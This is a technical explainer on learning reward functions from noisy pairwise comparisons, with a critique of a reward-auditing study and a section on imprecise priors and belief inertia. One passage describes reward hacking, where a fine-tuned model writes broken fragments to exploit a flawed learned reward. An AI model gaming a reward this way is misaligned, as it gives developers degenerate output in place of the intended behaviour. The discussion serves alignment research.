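Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons of guaranteed outcomes as an exception. Like the drinker's ranking of coffee, tea and water, these comparisons give only the order of preference. When actions have uncertain results, the best action also depends on how much more the person prefers one outcome to another.

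Feedback must determine the reward function more precisely if that function will be used in a new environment. They prove that if the feedback does not rule out redistribution, the learned reward function could imply any expected reward wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. This is compatible with the finding that a second environment can identify the reward, because redistribution is possible only if rewards depend on the next state, and Cao and colleagues assume that they depend only on the current state and action.

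Combining two sources of data helps if each rules out utility functions that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues found that, within one environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities about the utility function, so adding comparisons to demonstrations may help less than hoped. Data from several environments look more promising.

The table also shows that, surprisingly, noisy comparisons determine more than error-free ones. Suppose one course of events beats a second by 1 unit of reward and a third by 2 units. An error-free judge prefers the first every time in both comparisons, so these answers don't show which gap is larger. A judge with a common type of noise picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 2. The learner can infer the size of each gap from her error rates if it has many answers to each question and an accurate model of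 her errors.

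## Noisy comparisons with a known error model: auditing a language model's reward

Inferring the gaps between utilities from a person's error rates requires a model of her errors. For comparisons, the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model (Bradley and Terry, 1952). Developers of language models use it to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of replies. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it to infer from a language model's outputs which reward function trained it. The posterior narrowed a great deal, and the paper takes this as evidence that the reward function had become identifiable. Narrowing doesn't establish that, because a posterior can narrow while some combinations of weights stay exactly as uncertain as they were at the start.

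### The Bradley-Terry model

In this model, the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = σ(*u*(A) − *u*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. When the utilities are equal, the person picks each option half the time. When they differ by 1, the person picks the option with higher utility 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 99.3 per cent for a gap of 5.

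If the learner knows how reliable the person is, the frequencies of her answers determine the scale of her utilities, as they did for the entropy-regularised traveller. They don't determine a constant added to all her utilities. A later section no longer assumes that the learner knows her reliability.

Suppose again that utility is a weighted sum of features, such as a flat's size and closeness to work. If *d* lists the differences between the features of A and B, the formula becomes

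P(A over B) = σ(*w* · *d*)

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to feature differences. They add that comparisons identify only those directions of *w* that affect the differences. If every flat on the market has the same ceiling height, we can't learn the weight of ceiling height from comparisons. Similarly, comparing two of a language model's replies to the same prompt cancels out any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt.

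*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, reward functions more flexible than a weighted sum also converge to the true one, up to an added constant.

### How fast the posterior narrows

Suppose there is one unknown weight, and its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so the prior has a precision of 1. Each answer adds roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the precision, where *p* is the chance that the person picks A. Statisticians call *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² the Fisher information.

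If the answers are close to even, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 1/4, so with *d* = 1, *n* answers raise the precision to about 1 + *n*/4. The standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the precision, which gives about 0.20 after 100 answers and 0.10 after 400. The posterior therefore narrows roughly as 1/√*n*. Reaching a standard deviation of 0.001 would take about four million noisy answers, whereas bisection with error-free answers brought the range of a weight below 0.001 in ten questions.

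The choice of question still makes a difference. For a person whose true weight is 1, the information per answer varies with the feature difference as follows:

| Feature difference *d* | Chance of picking the better option | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

A comparison reveals little about the weight if the options barely differ, because noise mostly determines the answer, or if they differ enormously, because the person nearly always gives the same predictable answer. The best comparison here is one that the person gets right about 92 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* similarly recommends pairs that are relatively close in reward.

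With several weights, the precision becomes a matrix:

Λ = Λ<sub>0</sub> + Σ *p*(1 − *p*) *d d*<sup>T</sup>

Here Λ<sub>0</sub> is the precision matrix of the prior, the sum runs over all the comparisons, and *d d*<sup>T</sup> is the matrix of products of every pair of entries in *d*. Inverting Λ gives the approximate covariance matrix of the posterior, which holds the variance of each weight and the correlations between weights. Each comparison adds precision only along its own direction *d*. If the comparisons keep covering every direction, precision grows in proportion to *n* in all of them, so the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

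The Bernstein-von Mises theorem makes this exact. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) states that, given enough independent data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution. Its mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate (the weights that make the observed answers most probable), and its covariance is the inverse of the accumulated information. The prior's influence fades because Λ<sub>0</sub> stays the same size while the sum grows. Learners with different priors therefore come to agree if each prior gave some probability to the region around the true weights. They agree on the true weights if the Bradley-Terry model is right and the comparisons cover every direction.

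Katsevich proves that the normal approximation holds for logistic regression when *n* is much larger than the square of the number of weights, at least if the features are random draws from a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a language model of modest size, so the theorem would require *n* to be much larger than about 17 million. The approximation may be good with less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

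The theorem also doesn't require the model to be correct, as *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) emphasises. If the feedback model is wrong, the posterior can narrow just as steadily around wrong weights.

### A language model with a known reward

Developers often fine-tune (further train) a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and the developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward function to their choices, then train the model to produce replies that earn more reward. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. An auditor starts with the finished model and wants to know what reward it learned to pursue.

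Bou and colleagues tested their auditing method on models whose reward they knew. They fine-tuned six language models, each with up to about a billion parameters, to avoid text that a toxicity classifier would flag. The classifier, a program that rates how abusive a text is, stood in for human judgement. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, the original models wrote toxic continuations 12 to 26 per cent of the time, while most of the fine-tuned models did so 2 per cent of the time or less.

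Both versions of each model then wrote continuations of roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings. Each prompt gave one pair of continuations, and the method counted the detoxified model's text as the preferred one. Nobody compared the two texts, so it isn't obvious why the Bradley-Terry model should apply.

A formula that Liu and colleagues give for the best possible fine-tuned model supplies a reason. If *r* is the reward and τ the strength of the penalty, that model writes a text *y* after a prompt *x* with probability

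π\*(*y*|*x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/τ) / *Z*(*x*)

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that we see two texts, A and B, and know only that one came from each model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that A came from the fine-tuned model are π\*(A)·π<sub>ref</sub>(B) to π\*(B)·π<sub>ref</sub>(A). The reference probabilities and *Z* cancel, which leaves exp(*r*(A)/τ) to exp(*r*(B)/τ). Those are exactly the odds in a Bradley-Terry model with utilities *r*/τ.

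For an ideally fine-tuned model, the error model is correct, and anyone who knows τ also knows the scale. Real fine-tuning only approaches the optimum, and Bou and colleagues generated text with a common sampling method that excludes unlikely tokens, which the formula doesn't account for. Even so, their feedback model is better justified than most.

### Fitting the posterior in five rounds

Bou and colleagues computed each text's features by averaging the language model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers. They then standardised each feature to have an average of 0. The reward was a weighted sum of these features, with a normal prior on the weights.

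They approximated the posterior with a mean-field distribution, which gives every weight its own mean and variance but treats the weights as independent. The algorithm searches for means and variances that make the observed pairs probable without moving further from the prior than the data justify. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, had used a related approximation for the rewards of individual passages of text rather than for a shared set of weights.

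Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five equal rounds and ran the algorithm for 3,000 steps in each, using the posterior from one round as the prior for the next. They tracked how much the posterior contracted using the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the region where most of the posterior lies, so a lower value means a smaller region. In a mean-field approximation, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the variances.

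They compared this procedure with a single round on Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta:

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Calibration error for single texts | 0.102 | 0.094 |
| Remaining uncertainty about the weights, measured on single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |

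The AUROC is the chance that the learned reward ranks a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one, so guessing would score 0.5. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Five rounds somewhat improved the scores for single texts but made the ranking of pairs slightly worse, while the log-determinant fell by 701. Bou and colleagues concluded that sequential updating makes the reward far more identifiable, even where accuracy doesn't show the difference.

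With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose to 77.3 per cent and the AUROC to 0.916. They also tested the method on helpfulness, using a well-known set of prompts and replies, with another reward model as the ground truth. The larger model barely helped here, ranking 72.9 per cent of pairs correctly compared with 72.5 per cent for the smaller one, and the AUROC was 0.70 for both. Helpfulness seems harder to recover from these features than toxicity.

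The calibration results for pairs are harder to interpret. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. If the reward function ranks 24 per cent of pairs wrongly, each of those pairs has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so the score can't be below 0.06. Bou and colleagues report 0.0525 for the single round. They rescaled the probabilities before computing calibration, which may explain the mismatch. If so, the score doesn't describe the predictions behind the reported accuracy.

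### Five rounds or one batch

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five, because the posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of every answer, and grouping the factors differently doesn't change the product. If the single-round arm saw all the pairs, the large difference in log-determinants must come from the approximation or the optimisation.

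The mean-field approximation doesn't explain it either. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows that when the exact posterior is normal, the best mean-field approximation sets each variance to 1 divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of the precision matrix. Diagonal entries add up across rounds, just as the full matrices do, so five rounds should end with about the same variances as one batch. The match isn't perfect in a Bradley-Terry model, because the information in each answer depends on the current estimate of *p*, but nothing here suggests a gap of 701.

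A difference in the amount of data would account for most of the gap. Llama-3.2-1B's internal states have 2,048 entries. Suppose the features used all of them, the prior variance was 1, and every weight gained the same amount of precision. A log-determinant of −196 then means that each weight's precision rose by about 10 per cent. Five times as much information would raise it by about 50 per cent and bring the log-determinant to −833, close to the reported −897. The figures are therefore consistent with the single-round arm having used one fifth of the pairs. The published comparison doesn't give the number of pairs in that arm, and too few optimisation steps could also have contributed. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that splitting the data into rounds helps.

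Splitting can even do harm, because a mean-field posterior forgets correlations between rounds. Let the true weights be 1 and 0, with independent priors of mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the first round measures only the sum of the weights, the second measures only the first weight, and both measurements have a precision of 100 and happen to give exactly 1. Together they determine both weights:

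| Method | First weight (true value 1) | Second weight (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field, one batch | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Mean-field, two rounds | 0.75 | 0.50 |

After the first round, the two weights are strongly negatively correlated in the exact posterior, so a higher value for one implies a lower value for the other. The mean-field version drops this correlation, so learning about the first weight in the second round no longer affects the second weight. It estimates the second weight at 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is five standard deviations from the true value. The error would be smaller if every round contained a similar mix of pairs, as it would if the data were split randomly into fifths.

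### Two weights that always change together

A posterior can also contract without identifying the weights, even when the updating is exact. Suppose the reward depends on two features, freedom from insults and brevity, whose weights have independent standard normal priors. Suppose also that the detoxified model's text always has one more unit of each feature than the baseline's. The probability of every answer then depends only on the sum of the weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>.

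If *I* is the total information from all the comparisons, the precision matrix has 1 + *I* in both diagonal entries and *I* in the other two. Inverting it gives

variance of the sum = 2 / (1 + 2*I*)

variance of the difference = 2

determinant of the covariance = 1 / (1 + 2*I*)

The pairs contain no evidence about the difference between the weights, so its variance stays at its prior value of 2. The determinant still goes to zero because it is the product of the variances along all the directions, and one of those variances is shrinking.

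A mean-field approximation makes matters worse. It gives each weight a variance of 1/(1 + *I*) and no correlation, so it reports a variance of 2/(1 + *I*) for the difference:

| Information *I* | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Log-determinant | Variance of the difference, mean-field | Log-determinant, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 2 | −3.0 | 0.18 | −4.8 |
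| 100 | 0.010 | 2 | −5.3 | 0.020 | −9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | −7.6 | 0.002 | −13.8 |

If the true weights are 1 and 0, so that only insults matter, each comparison adds about 0.2 and the third row takes roughly 500 comparisons. By then the exact posterior puts the sum of the weights near 1, but the comparisons don't determine how that sum divides between them. Because the priors are the same for both weights, the posterior mean of each is about one half. A language model fine-tuned on that mean would be rewarded as much for one unit of brevity as for one unit of freedom from insults, however many pairs the learner had seen. The exact posterior at least shows that the split is uncertain, since the difference between the weights has a standard deviation of 1.41. In the mean-field version, that standard deviation is only 0.14.

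Margossian and Saul prove that mean-field approximations to correlated normal posteriors always understate the determinant and at least some of the variances. The two errors can differ greatly in size. If many weights have pairwise correlations of 0.9, for example, every variance is about ten times too small, but the log-determinant per weight is almost right. On non-normal posteriors, they found the variances were too small on average but not in every case.

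A better test of identification would compare the posterior variance in each direction with its prior variance. In this example, the ratios after 500 comparisons are 1/201 and 1, so the comparisons have not reduced the variance in the second direction at all. With 2,048 features, the full precision matrix has about four million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

### What else lowers the log-determinant

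Bou and colleagues interpret a falling log-determinant as a sign of growing identifiability and a rising one as a sign of conflicting or uninformative pairs. In a Bradley-Terry model, however, conflicting answers tend to lower it. Take one weight with a prior variance of 1 and 100 comparisons with *d* = 1. If the person picks A 95 times, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.35. If she answers by tossing a coin and picks A 50 times, it is about 0.20. Each answer adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the posterior's precision, where *p* is the modelled probability of picking A. This term is largest when *p* is one half, so random answers narrow the posterior faster. The posterior correctly narrows around a weight of zero in the coin example, but we can't tell from the narrowing alone whether the answers contain any preference.

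Log-determinants also depend on the number of weights. On toxicity, the log-determinant was −1,285 for the larger Llama model and −897 for the smaller one, which Bou and colleagues count as evidence that rewards become more identifiable with scale. But the larger model's internal states have 4,096 entries, twice as many as the smaller model's. If the features used all of them, the average per weight is −0.31 for the larger model and −0.44 for the smaller, so a typical weight's posterior narrowed less in the larger model, starting from the same prior. The helpfulness results show the same pattern, at −0.29 and −0.38.

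The posterior over the weights had not narrowed much either. The prior variance was 1, so an average log variance of −0.44 means the typical standard deviation had fallen by about 20 per cent. Even if every prompt in the collection had supplied a pair, there would have been about 99,000 pairs for 2,048 weights, whereas Katsevich's condition requires more than 4.2 million.

### Findings that do not depend on contraction

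The prediction results are credible because the toxicity classifier provided an independent check. An AUROC of 0.832, or 0.916 with the larger model, shows that the learned reward agrees with much of the reward used in training. It can't show that the weights are right, since in the two-weight example every way of dividing the total weight between insults and brevity ranks the observed pairs the same. It is also weak evidence of agreement on texts unlike those the two models wrote.

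Fine-tuning is a tougher test because it moves the model towards unfamiliar texts. Liu and colleagues describe how a model can drift towards outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons and score well only because the learned reward is wrong. This is called reward hacking. Bou and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline model on the mean reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments that broke off or lost the topic. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the classifier.

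Contraction of the posterior didn't cause that improvement, because the fine-tuning used only the posterior mean. The later rewards drew on two to five times as many pairs and had better means. The reward hacking in round one probably came from estimation error due to too little data, rather than from a failure to identify the weights. More pairs of the same kind stopped the hacking, but they can't shrink an identified set.

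The method's warnings about unusual text are only partly reliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tested whether the variance of the reward could identify the altered texts. The variance scored an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. It also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, but much of that correlation follows from the formula. In a mean-field approximation, the variance of a text's reward is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight. Because the features average 0, this sum is a kind of squared distance from the average text, even under the prior, before any training on pairs. The variance can therefore flag strange texts without reflecting the information that the pairs provide about the reward. It is least dependable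 for texts that combine familiar features in a new way, such as a long text without insults in the two-weight example, because the approximation discards the correlations between weights that would mark these texts as uncertain.

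## Noisy answers and very weak priors

Learners with different priors usually come to agree after seeing enough noisy comparisons, but the priors in a near-ignorant set may not. Such a set starts with expectations for the quantity of interest that span the whole possible range. Piatti and colleagues proved that if every recorded answer has some chance of being a mistake, this range never shrinks, however small the chance and however many answers arrive. This holds even if the learner knows the error rate exactly. Leaving out the most extreme priors or changing how the learner updates restores learning, but philosophers disagree about whether either step is legitimate.

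### A hidden preference and a recorded answer

Piatti and colleagues consider an unobservable latent variable and a manifest variable that carries information about it. In their example, the latent variable is whether a patient is ill, and the manifest variable is whether a medical test is positive. The doctor knows the test's false positive and false negative rates. The unknown is the proportion of the population that is ill.

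They don't discuss preferences, but the set-up translates directly. Suppose that on each of many occasions a person prefers either A or B, independently of the other occasions, and let θ be the unknown chance that she prefers A. Her answer goes on record, and with probability *e* the record is wrong, perhaps because she pressed the wrong button. The learner knows *e*. The chance that the record reads "B" is then

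P("B") = (1 − *e*)(1 − θ) + *e*θ

Unlimited answers would determine θ. If *q* is the long-run frequency of "A" and the error rate *e* is below one half, θ = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). For example, with an error rate of 1 per cent, a frequency of 0.794 means θ is 0.8. The identified set therefore contains a single value, and a learner with an ordinary prior will find it.

The imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2 is an example of a near-ignorant set of priors. With two options, its priors are the beta distributions Beta(2*t*, 2(1 − *t*)), one for every *t* between 0 and 1. The expected value of θ under each prior is *t*, so the lower and upper expectations start at 0 and 1.

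### One answer, with and without errors

Suppose the first record is "B". If records are never wrong, the expected value of θ becomes 2*t*/3, because the prior counts as two imaginary answers, 2*t* of them for A, and the real answer brings the total to three. This approaches 2/3 as *t* approaches 1, so one answer has lowered the upper expectation from 1 to 2/3.

If records can be wrong, there are two explanations for the "B". Either she preferred B and the record is right, which has probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*), or she preferred A and the record is wrong, which has probability *e·t*. Given the record, the probability of a mistake is

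*m* = *e·t* / (*e·t* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*))

A mistaken "B" counts as an answer for A, so the new expected value of θ is (2*t* + *m*)/3. The table shows the results for an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Prior expectation *t* | Probability that the "B" is a mistake | New expectation if *e* = 0 | New expectation if *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 0.633 | 0.687 |
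| 0.99 | 50% | 0.660 | 0.827 |
| 0.999 | 91% | 0.666 | 0.969 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 0.667 | 0.997 |

As *t* approaches 1, so does *m*, and the new expectation approaches (2 + 1)/3 = 1. The upper expectation therefore stays at 1. This happens because the set contains priors under which a preference for B is arbitrarily rare, and when such a preference is much rarer than a recording error, a "B" is probably an error.

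Statisticians rarely worry about such errors, and the first row shows why. Under a uniform prior, an error rate of 1 per cent changes the result only from 0.333 to 0.337, so leaving errors out of the model does little harm. Piatti and colleagues point out that leaving them out isn't safe with sets of priors, because whether an error rate is negligible depends on how weak the prior beliefs are. In a near-ignorant set, no positive error rate is negligible.

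More answers don't narrow the range. If she always prefers A, a hundred records of "B" in a row still have a positive probability, 0.01<sup>100</sup>. For the expectation to remain at one half or more after those records, *t* has to be within about 10<sup>−196</sup> of 1. The set includes such priors because it contains every *t* below 1, though no one would choose them deliberately. If she is instead recorded as picking A 80 times in 100, the error-free model gives a range two percentage points wide, but with an error rate of 1 per cent, or even one in a billion, the range is still 0 to 1.

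### Why the range cannot shrink

The general result, Theorem 2 of Piatti and colleagues, applies to any bounded continuous function *f* of the unknown chances. Suppose the upper expectation of *f* equals the maximum of *f* before any data are observed. If the observed data have positive probability at every point where *f* reaches that maximum, and this probability varies continuously near those points, then the upper expectation is still the maximum after the data. The same holds for the lower expectation and the minimum. It follows (Corollary 3) that if the data have positive probability whatever the chances are, every quantity that was vacuous before the data is vacuous afterwards.

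The proof has two steps. First, a prior whose expected value for *f* is close to the maximum must put nearly all its probability where *f* is close to the maximum. If the expected value of θ is 0.9999, for instance, the probability that θ is below 0.99 can't exceed 1 per cent, since otherwise the average would be lower. Second, Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the likelihood. If the likelihood is at least *c* > 0 near the maximum and at most *L* everywhere, the data can raise the odds that *f* is not close to its maximum by a factor of at most *L/c*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, one answer changes the odds by a factor of at most 99, and *n* answers by at most 99<sup>*n*</sup>. However large this factor is, the set contains priors that make those values of *f* so improbable that they remain improbable after the update.

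The argument fails if the error rate is zero, as when the learner observes choices directly, because even a single "B" is then impossible at θ = 1, which makes *c* zero.

The result holds even though each posterior in the set narrows around the true θ and any two of them eventually agree. The posteriors converge at different speeds, and at every stage some have hardly moved from their priors. Those posteriors determine the upper and lower expectations, so the set may not contract even when every posterior in it converges.

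### Answers that can have only one explanation

For the imprecise Dirichlet model with a finite number of possible records, Piatti and colleagues give conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient. Their Theorem 7 has three parts, which in terms of preferences are as follows:

- If every record is possible under every preference, the probability that she prefers any given option next time stays between 0 and 1.
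- The upper probability of A falls below 1 if and only if the learner has seen a record that is impossible when she prefers A.
- The lower probability of A rises above 0 if and only if the learner has seen a record that is possible only when she prefers A.

Suppose an online form has option A already selected. A careless person who prefers B may submit the form unchanged, but nobody who prefers A ever switches to B. A single "B" therefore proves that the person preferred B on that occasion, so the upper probability of A falls to 2/3. An "A" might result from carelessness, so even a million of them leave the lower probability of A at 0. This one-sided learning requires, in the paper's phrase, "at least a partial perfection of the observational process", which few ways of collecting preferences offer.

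Piatti and colleagues show that the problem also arises with finer measurements, where the learner observes a number normally distributed around a different mean for each preference. A rating or a response time might behave roughly like this. No observation rules out either preference, because a normal distribution gives every value a positive density.

The argument also applies to the Bradley-Terry model, although the paper doesn't discuss it. If the difference between two utilities lies between −5 and 5, every answer has a probability of at least about 0.7 per cent, and a set of priors that is vacuous about the difference stays vacuous. If the difference is unbounded, the theorem's condition can fail, because a contrary answer becomes ever less likely as the difference grows. But this doesn't guarantee learning. If the set contains every normal prior with a variance of 1 and any mean, a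 single comparison between the two options shifts each mean by at most one unit, so after any number of answers the posterior means still cover the whole line.

### Working with the records instead

Piatti and colleagues examine three ways to try to avoid the problem by learning about the records, which are visible, instead of the preferences behind them.

The learner can place a near-ignorant set on the chance that the next record is "A". With an error rate of 1 per cent, this chance must lie between 0.01 and 0.99. Every sequence of records has positive probability throughout that interval, so Corollary 3's argument applies again. The range therefore stays at 0.01 to 0.99, and the learner can't even predict the next record.

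Alternatively, the learner can ignore those limits, apply the ordinary imprecise Dirichlet model to the records, and correct for errors at the end. After one "B", the model puts the chance of recording "A" between 0 and 2/3. Correcting for errors then puts θ between −0.01 and 0.67, but θ is a chance and can't be negative. The negative values arise because the model allows chances of recording "A" that the error rate rules out.

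The remaining option is to treat the records as perfect. Piatti and colleagues note that most people who apply the model do this, and often get useful results even though the assumption is nearly always false. They leave the conflict between their theorem and this experience as an open problem. The effect of leaving out extreme priors suggests a partial answer.

### Leaving out the extreme priors

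The proof depends on priors that come arbitrarily close to certainty. Piatti and colleagues suggest excluding priors closer to certainty than some minimum distance, and report that learning resumed in preliminary experiments when they did. In the example, the simplest restriction keeps *t* between 0.05 and 0.95. The upper expectation then starts at 0.95, and one "B" lowers it to (1.9 + 0.161)/3, or about 0.69.

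The table follows the upper expectation of θ through a run of "B" records.

| "B" records in a row | No errors, every *t* | 1% errors, every *t* | 1% errors, *t* from 0.05 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.687 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.019 |

The second and fourth columns are close, so a learner who wrongly assumes perfect records gets almost the same upper values as one who models the errors and leaves out the extreme priors. This may be why the common practice works when errors are rare. It wouldn't work with frequent errors. If a person always prefers B but 20 per cent of her records are wrong, a learner who ignores errors will settle on θ = 0.2 instead of 0.

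The choice of bounds matters much less after several answers than after one. If the largest *t* is 0.999 instead of 0.95, the upper expectation is 0.97 instead of 0.69 after one "B", and 0.168 instead of 0.160 after ten. In this example, someone who can collect ten answers doesn't need to choose the bounds carefully, as long as there are some.

With this restriction, the learner is no longer near-ignorant about the quantity of interest. Before any answers, it assumes that the expected value of θ is at most 0.95, and no observation supports this number. The restriction also breaks one of two principles that, as Piatti and colleagues explain, make near-ignorance attractive. The symmetry principle requires that an ignorant learner favour no outcome over another. The embedding principle requires that the probability of an outcome not depend on how the learner divides up the alternatives. Walley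 proved that a learner can coherently satisfy both only by letting the probability of every outcome range from 0 to 1. Equal bounds satisfy only the symmetry principle. If the learner splits B into two options and gives each of the three options a share of at least 0.05, the upper expectation for A starts at 0.90 instead of 0.95, although nothing about A has changed.

Bounding the prior expectation is also not enough. In the example, the total weight *s* of every prior is 2, but a larger set might include priors of any weight. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder analyses such a set for a coin of unknown bias whose tosses are observed without error. He requires every prior to have an expectation inside some interval, say from 0.05 to 0.95, and to give positive probability to every range of biases. He proves that after any sequence of tosses, the posterior expectations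 still cover the whole interval. This happens because a prior can have an expectation inside the interval and still have so much weight that the tosses barely change it. For example, a beta prior with an expectation of 0.95 and a weight of one million still has an expectation of 0.95, to two decimal places, after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

Vallinder also suggests that learning would be possible if the ratio between the two parameters of the beta distribution stayed between 1/*m* and *m* for some number *m*. This seems to be a mistake. The ratio determines the prior's expectation but not its weight, so his theorem still applies to this set. An upper limit on the weight restores learning about the coin. With noisy answers, the learner also needs bounds that keep the expectation away from 0 and 1.

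### Discarding priors that fit the data badly

Another remedy starts with the near-ignorant set but discards some priors after seeing the data. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) proposes a rule of this kind for economic models of people who aren't confident in any single probability. The learner keeps a prior only if the probability it gives the observed data is at least α times the highest given by any prior in the set, where α is between 0 and 1. The learner then updates the remaining priors by Bayes' rule. Setting α to 0 keeps every prior, as in the usual method, and setting it to 1 keeps only the priors that fit best.

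In the running example, a prior with expectation *t* gives the first "B" a probability of 0.99 − 0.98*t*, which is at most 0.99. With α = 0.1, the learner drops every prior that gives "B" a probability below 0.099, which removes every *t* above 0.909. The upper expectation falls from 1 to 0.64. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0099, and every prior in the set gives "B" a probability above 0.01, so the learner keeps them all and the upper expectation stays at 1. After a second "B", the learner drops all *t* above about 0.973 and the upper expectation falls to 0.50, so the more lenient test delays learning but doesn't prevent it.

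Epstein and Schneider prove that under their rule all the posteriors converge on the same parameter value. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible values and that every prior that doesn't exclude that value gives it at least some fixed minimum probability. A near-ignorant set like the one here meets neither assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply. The calculation above still suggests that the rule works in this case, because the test removes exactly the priors that keep the range wide.

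A simpler rule would drop a prior as soon as it gave an answer a probability below a fixed threshold. Vallinder points out that the result can then depend on the order of the evidence, and that the learner may end up with no priors at all. With a threshold of 5 per cent, for example, the prior with *t* = 0.95 gives "B" a probability of 5.9 per cent if it comes first, but only 4.3 per cent after an "A". The learner therefore drops this prior if it sees "A" and then "B", but keeps it if the order is reversed. Epstein and Schneider's rule avoids both problems. After each answer, the learner retests every prior on the full set of records, so the order doesn't matter and a discarded prior can return. The threshold is relative, so the prior that fits best always passes.

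A harder objection is that the evidence supports the choice of α no more than it supported the bounds on *t*. Bayes' rule already accounts for how well each value of θ fits the data. Discarding priors as well treats a "B" as evidence against certain priors, in addition to evidence against a high θ. This is hard to justify if the set is meant to list the opinions that the evidence permits, but it may be acceptable if the set is used to check how much the conclusions depend on the prior. A prior that made the data a thousand times less probable than its rivals did is a poor choice for such a check.

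Epstein and Schneider designed the rule for a broader problem, in which the learner also has several feedback models and can't tell which applies on a given occasion. In their example, there is a series of urns with five balls each. One ball has the same colour in every urn, decided at the start by a coin toss. Before each draw, an unknown administrator replaces the other four, with at least one black and one white among them. With α = 0.1, after five draws of which three are black, the probability that the fixed ball is black lies between 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 0.001, the range of posterior probabilities widens between the fifth draw and the twentieth, even though 60 per cent of the draws are still black, because a longer series allows more explanations of what the administrators did. The range narrows later. In the long run, the learner becomes sure of the fixed ball's colour, but never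 of the chance that the next draw will be black.

### The dispute over belief inertia

When a set of priors fails to respond to evidence, philosophers call it "belief inertia". They came to the problem by asking which priors a rational person's set should contain. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of priors, holds that a single precise probability usually goes beyond the evidence, and that the set should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence. For a coin about which someone knows nothing, this is nearly every function, and the set's probabilities for heads on the next toss still range from 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. Joyce accepts this result because, as Vallinder quotes him, "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about how data should change one's beliefs, and a person who is truly ignorant has no such views.

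This is easier to accept for a mysterious coin than for ordinary life, but Vallinder argues that the problem can't be confined to coins. Before a person has any evidence, he reasons, hardly any probability function is ruled out. Some rules connect beliefs to known chances, such as the rule that someone who knows a coin's chance of heads is 0.3 should be 30 per cent confident of heads. But these rules apply only once she has learned a chance, and she never learns one by watching outcomes. She might infer a chance from the coin's symmetry, but only if she already trusts a physical theory under which symmetry matters and the time of day doesn't. To defer to experts, she must know who they are. He concludes that she must be maximally uncertain about every proposition that her evidence doesn't strictly prove or refute.

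In one of Vallinder's examples, his friend Jakob loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal tonight seems too low, and 0.9 seems too high. But if Vallinder is right, both belong in the set on Joyce's view, and no number of shared dinners would remove them.

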